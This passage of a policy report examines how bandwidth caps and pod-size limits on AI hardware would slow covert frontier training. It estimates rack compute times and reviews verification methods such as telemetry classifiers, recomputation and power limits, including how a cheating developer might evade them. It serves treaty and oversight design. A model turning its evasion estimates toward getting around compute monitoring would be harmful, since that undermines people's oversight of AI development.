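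The gap between exchanges matters just as much. If Covenant's compression worked in both directions and with 500 steps between exchanges, as in the first DiLoCo paper, a cap of 1 MB/s would slow the trillion-weight run by a factor of 6.5, and Scher and Thiergart's cap would slow it by a factor of about 45. No cap that allows text serving would then come near a hundredfold slowdown. So far the evidence suggests that the compression would not work with such long gaps. The groups that trained larger models chose 24 or 30 steps, and Lidin and colleagues say that INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run, lost quality because it took 100 steps between exchanges.

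Many frontier models also differ from Covenant's in being mixture-of-experts models. Each learner can balance the load among the experts only for its own text, so the Decoupled DiLoCo Team was mildly surprised that its method worked on such models. The team tested models with up to 3.8 billion active weights. No run has used Covenant's compression to train a trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model across hundreds of replicas.

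Volunteers on the internet have links of perhaps 10 to 60 MB/s, and companies with several data centres can buy much faster ones. Neither group gains much from reducing traffic to 1 MB/s. The lack of training methods that need so little is therefore weak evidence that they are impossible. An agreement that capped pods would give some developers a strong reason to look for them.

### What the prototype's monitor saw

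Only Sarbakysh and Moskvin have run DiLoCo against an interconnect limit. It cut the traffic between their two nodes from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still set off the alarm.

Training reportedly still made progress, but the experiment can't show much about quality. At two bytes per weight, a full set of changes to the 8-billion-weight model is 16 GB, so 100 GB allows about six exchanges at most. The experiment also used only two replicas, so it avoided the problems that come with large numbers of them. The ordinary run transferred 10 TB, more than an efficient run would need, because it fetched weights as well as gradients over the network. This makes the hundredfold saving look larger.

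The bursts that set off the alarm come from the plain version of DiLoCo. Engineers developed the streaming version to eliminate them, because bursts waste network capacity. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite the streaming version but didn't test it. Spreading an exchange over time doesn't reduce its total traffic, so their cumulative limit of 2 GB per hour is a better safeguard than a limit on peaks. One uncompressed exchange of even this small model is eight times the hourly limit. With Covenant's settings, a pod training a trillion-weight model would send over 300 GB per hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list as an open question whether a dangerous training run could work with substantially less traffic than theirs.

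### Each replica has to fit in one pod

Defenders of a cap can answer much of this by pointing out that DiLoCo and its successors reduce traffic between replicas but not within them, so under a cap each replica would still have to fit in a single pod. Each replica of Covenant's 72-billion-weight model fitted on eight GPUs.

A trillion-weight model needs much more memory. Training usually stores two extra numbers per weight, which the optimizer uses to adjust its steps, so the full state is about three trillion numbers. At four bytes each, that is 12 TB, which barely fits in the 13.5 TB of fast memory in the 72-GPU rack that Lucid Computing modelled and leaves little space for the calculation itself. At two bytes each, it is 6 TB, which fits comfortably. Eight GPUs from that rack have only 1.5 TB, too little for either format. SparseLoCo must also store its leftovers, although Lidin and colleagues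 moved these to ordinary memory between exchanges.

The reply therefore depends on how tightly the agreement limits pod size. A cap on bandwidth alone lets developers build pods big enough for one replica of any model they want to train, and large pods also make inference cheaper. If the agreement kept pods too small for a frontier model, a developer would have to split each replica across capped links, and none of these methods would help with that.

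## Limiting pod size as well as bandwidth

An uplink cap does not restrict a training run that fits inside one pod, because the run does not need to send gradients outside it. A threshold must therefore limit both the size of a pod and the bandwidth of its link to the outside. The revoked Executive Order 14110 paired computing speed with network speed, but only to decide which clusters owners had to report.

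Pod size matters even for runs that would normally use thousands of chips, because a developer can always fall back on a single pod. The longest that any cap can make a run last is therefore

time on one pod = operations in the run ÷ (pod's peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a machine's peak speed that it reaches in practice. A regulator has to shrink the pod to lengthen training time.

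### What one rack can do in a year

Nvidia rates its 72-GPU GB200 rack at 720 petaFLOP/s (7.2 × 10^17 operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilization, about what Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, the rack performs about 9 × 10^24 operations in a year.

The 54-day stretch of Llama's training took about 3 × 10^25 operations, since the cluster processed 2.6 million tokens per second at roughly 2,450 billion operations per token. One rack would need a little over three years to repeat it. A run of 10^27 operations, which Lucid Computing uses as its example of a frontier run, would take the rack about 110 years.

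The real times are probably twice as long, because Nvidia's listed speed appears to assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips numbers known to be zero. Ordinary training doesn't use it. Nvidia lists the same 8-bit speed for the GB300, the successor to this rack, and notes that such figures are "with sparsity unless otherwise noted". SemiAnalysis puts the GB200's dense speed, meaning its speed without sparsity, at 5,000 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 360 petaFLOP/s for the rack.

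Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, already on sale, also has 72 GPUs, but Nvidia lists its dense 8-bit speed as 1,260 petaFLOP/s, 3.5 times the GB200's. Nvidia projects that a developer could train a large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many of the new GPUs. The table therefore repeats the calculation for a rack four times as fast.

| Rack, at 40% utilization | Operations in a year | Llama's 54-day stretch | A run of 10^27 operations |
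|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, advertised speed | 9 × 10^24 | 3.2 years | 110 years |
| GB200, dense speed | 4.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 years | 220 years |
| Four times as fast, advertised speed | 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.8 years | 28 years |
| Four times as fast, dense speed | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 years | 55 years |

A developer with one GB200 rack and no uplink could thus repeat most of Llama's training in about 44 times as long as Meta took, or about 11 times as long with the faster rack. Both are well short of a hundredfold slowdown. Llama is no longer a frontier model, but the parties to an agreement might still want to stop others from training its equal. The European Union's AI Act sets an even lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The faster rack would pass that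 threshold in under seven months.

The 10^27 run looks far too large for a single rack, but that offers protection only while a dangerous model still needs that much computing. If better training methods cut the requirement tenfold, the faster rack would need five and a half years. Another tenfold cut would reduce that to about seven months. Scher and Thiergart list this kind of progress as a weakness of their proposal.

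### How large the proposals let a pod be

The proposals measure size in different units, so the next table converts them all to H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft agreement defines an H100-equivalent using a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The last column assumes dense 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

| Group of chips | H100-equivalents | Fast memory | Time to repeat Llama's 54-day stretch |
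|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's registration line | 16 | 1.3 TB | 74 years |
| Scher and Thiergart's pod of H100s | 128 | 10.2 TB | 9 years |
| Lucid Computing's pod, one GB200 rack | about 180 | 13.4 TB | 6.5 years |
| One Vera Rubin rack, for comparison | about 640 | 20.7 TB | 1.9 years |

Under MIRI's proposal, owners may build clusters above the threshold, but they have to register them and accept monitoring. The 74-year figure is theoretical, because the working data for training Llama would not fit in 1.3 TB.

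Scher and Thiergart wanted a pod large enough to serve models efficiently "but not too much larger". They note that about ten chips could hold the best models of 2024, but that serving them from more is much more efficient. A regulator could also restrict inference by setting a smaller limit, since a pod of four chips could not serve a large model at a useful speed.

A limit stated in racks loosens with every generation of chips. One rack meant about 180 H100-equivalents with GB200s and means about 640 with Vera Rubin. A limit on computing speed alone avoids that but creates a problem for inference, because memory has grown more slowly than speed. About 20 of the new GPUs would reach a limit of 180 H100-equivalents, and together they have only 5.9 TB of fast memory, less than half the GB200 rack's. A limit on memory alone would let speed grow, since the new GPUs that fit under the GB200 rack's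 13.4 TB would have more than twice its speed.

The size limit therefore probably needs one number for arithmetic and another for memory, which, with bandwidth, would give the threshold three numbers. MIRI took a step in this direction in April 2026 by adding a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s. The researcher behind that limit had built a simulator that extrapolates published experiments on distributed training to sizes nobody has tried. By the simulator's estimate, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret training run on unregistered hardware and forces the developer to use five times as many sites.

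### A pod too small for the next model

Lucid Computing's design depends most heavily on memory. Its uplink cap is loose, at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction averaged over a minute, so Lucid would make each pod just large enough to serve the largest model the agreement allows. Its example is a model of 6 trillion weights, its guess at the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable, served from one GB200 rack.

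Suppose a developer wants to train a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion weights. Serving a model takes about one byte of memory per weight, but training takes 8 bytes with a memory-saving recipe and 16 with an ordinary one. The training run would therefore need 480 to 960 TB, as much fast memory as 36 to 71 racks hold, which rules out DiLoCo with one replica per pod.

The developer would have to split each replica's layers over many racks and send every token's activations through the capped links. Lucid's estimate of the penalty goes as follows:

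1. It lets the developer use the rack's ordinary memory as well, which brings the smallest possible number of racks per replica down to 16.
2. A token's activations are a list of 16,384 two-byte numbers, about 32 KB. They cross 15 boundaries on the way forward, and gradients of the same size cross them on the way back, which comes to about 1 MB per token.
3. At 125 MB/s, each rack can receive enough data for about 127 tokens per second. Without a cap it could train on 12,000 per second, so the run slows about 94-fold.
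4. A router delivers every incoming message to a randomly chosen rack. Only one rack in 16 holds the layers that need a given message, so the developer has to send it about 16 times on average. This raises the slowdown to about 1,500.
5. Compressing the activations to a quarter of their size brings it down to about 370.

Lucid rounds this to a penalty of at least 350 times and expects the real penalty to be 1,000 times or more. Even with 10,000 racks (720,000 GPUs), the developer would need about four years to finish a run of 10^27 operations.

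Nobody has tested any of this. Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, wrote the estimate. Lucid sells verification technology and is building the prototype, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Most of the assumptions favour the cheater, as the company intended. For example, the estimate ignores hardware failures, and the compression it allows the cheater has worked only in fine-tuning models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

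But the estimate assumes the rack's advertised speed, which favours the design. At the dense speed, an unrestricted rack would train only half as fast, so the penalty would be about 185 instead of 370. The four years wouldn't change, because the speed of the link sets them.

Most of the penalty comes from the router, which contributes a factor of 16 and raises the total above a hundredfold. Without it, the cap would slow the compressed run only about 24-fold, or 12-fold at the dense speed. Lucid considers this its most important remaining risk, because the router's effect depends on which racks are behind it. The company recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically.

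The penalty also depends on the tenfold jump in model size. Developers often make smaller jumps, and Lucid says anyone doing so should recalculate the penalty. For a model only twice as large as the permitted one, if computing per token grows in proportion, the same formula gives a penalty of about 75 at the advertised speed and under 40 at the dense speed.

Lucid excludes models that fit in one pod, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside a pod. At 8 bytes per weight, a GB200 rack has enough fast memory to train a model of about 1.7 trillion weights, or 3.8 trillion if the developer also uses ordinary memory. Trillion-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 are well below both limits.

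Lucid's formula doesn't support its claim that the router and the cap would at least stop developers from spreading such a run over several pods when the replicas average their updates. The router wastes bandwidth only when a message is useful to just a few racks, and every replica needs the same average. That leaves only the 125 MB/s cap, which would slow training of a trillion-weight model by a factor of 1.7 to 15 with the compression used in Covenant's run, depending on how the replicas exchange their updates. So Lucid's design might keep developers from training much larger models than those already in use, but it would do little to stop them from training new models of the same size or smaller.

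### Why operators want larger pods

Serving is cheaper from large pods, mainly because the chips that share a model's experts have to exchange data for every token. In a typical example, *LatentMoE* (2026), a design study for such models, spreads the experts of Qwen3, a model with 235 billion weights, over 64 GPUs so that the traffic stays on one rack's fast links. At one byte per weight, two GPUs could hold the whole model, so the other 62 serve to increase speed and the number of users. *FastAFD* (2026) describes tests of three models of 229 to 397 billion weights on groups of up to 72 GPUs, a full rack.

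Nvidia's projections suggest that fast rack-wide links help inference much more than training. Nvidia projects that its GB200 rack will be 30 times as fast as H100 servers joined by InfiniBand at serving very large models in real time, but only 4 times as fast at training. These are a seller's figures, and part of the gain comes from better chips. Still, a rule that broke racks into small pods would hurt inference, which it is meant to permit, more than the training it is meant to prevent.

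Large simulations need even more chips in one group, since some fill thousands of nodes. A pod small enough to restrain training would not hold them, so scientists would need the same exemptions under a size limit as under a bandwidth limit.

The conflict over serving would be fairly mild at first. A rack of the current size can serve a model of several trillion weights at good speed, but would take centuries to train a 10^27-operation model by itself. An agreement that stopped frontier training would also keep the largest models from growing, so operators wouldn't need bigger pods to hold them. But they would press hard for permission to use newer chips. Nvidia projects that the Vera Rubin rack will serve a trillion-weight model at a tenth of the GB200's cost per token. Allowing whole racks of these chips would raise the computing power of each pod 3.5-fold.

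An agreement that only slowed training down would face a harder choice between keeping training slow and allowing pods large enough to run the largest models. If developers eventually released a 60-trillion-weight model, operators would need about four Vera Rubin racks to hold it with some room left for users' requests. A pod of that size could perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the executive order, in about 19 months without using its uplink. A regulator who wanted that to take ten years could allow only about 400 H100-equivalents per pod, which is less than one Vera Rubin rack.

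### Checks other than traffic volume

Inspectors could allow larger pods if they had a way to tell what was happening inside them. Researchers have proposed three kinds of evidence, each of which would show something that a byte count can't.

The first is telemetry, the data a chip reports about its own operation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings once per second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic to the rest of the computer. They trained a classifier on about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other software across nine Nvidia GPU models. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the permitted work. The readings reveal nothing about a model's weights or data.

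This method has a physical basis. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as reading it. The signal is present even when a run never uses the uplink, which a bandwidth cap would miss. The method would presumably label reinforcement learning rollouts as inference, since the chips are running inference, but the pod that updates the weights should stand out.

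Rahman and Tajdari also tested disguised training runs. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of those spread over several GPUs. In the hardest single-GPU tests, which used disguises it had not seen before, it caught 43 to 87 percent. They used nodes of up to eight GPUs, so nobody knows how the method performs on a 72-GPU rack. The result also holds only if inspectors can trust the readings, so the chips would need tamper-resistant hardware to sign them.

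Recomputation establishes that an output came from a declared model and input. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a device at the edge of the data centre could record a timestamped hash of all traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, inspectors re-run only a random sample of the work, which keeps the amount of recomputation low.

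A small sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If inspectors recompute a share *q* of all outputs and *k* of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

With one output in a thousand recomputed and 3,000 false ones, the chance is 95 percent.

Inspectors used to face the objection that the same model doesn't always give exactly the same answer, because chips round numbers in an order that varies. Inspectors would therefore have had to accept approximate matches. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that the output of common serving software can be reproduced down to the last bit, without slowing the original computation, if the operator records the right details. Cankaya also emulated the results of one type of Nvidia GPU in software on another.

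Matching outputs doesn't show what else the chips did. Inspectors could estimate that from electricity use, but in the worst case calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a power meter alone sets no useful limit on hidden work. If inspectors also re-run the declared work on their own hardware to measure how much electricity it uses, and every other restriction in the paper applies, hidden work can take up at most about 6 percent of capacity. A limit like that works well with a small pod. Six percent of a GB200 rack's capacity is about 2.7 × 10^23 operations a year, so even a 10^25-operation run would take 37 years.

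The third proposal limits how much data and computing each piece of work may use. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) define compartmentalization, a property they argue inference naturally has and frontier training can't have. A data centre's work is compartmentalized if the operator can divide it into separate pieces, each of which starts from a fixed model, takes in a small amount of data and uses a limited amount of computing.

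Reproducing a training run takes far more data than reproducing an inference request. A request of a million tokens is about 2 MB of text, and anyone with the model can reproduce the answer from that. A model trained on a trillion tokens depends on all 2 TB of them, a million times as much. Dividing the training into single steps doesn't help the developer, because each step starts from the weights and optimizer data left by the previous one, about 8 TB for a trillion-weight model. The same would be true of a run that never left its pod.

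Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre would fail their checks during a frontier training run, whatever algorithm the developer used, and that an operator could pass without revealing confidential information. If they are right, inspectors would depend much less on limits on pod size, and operators could build pods as large as inference requires. Scientific work would still need separate treatment, because a long simulation also carries terabytes of data from each step to the next and would probably fail the same checks.
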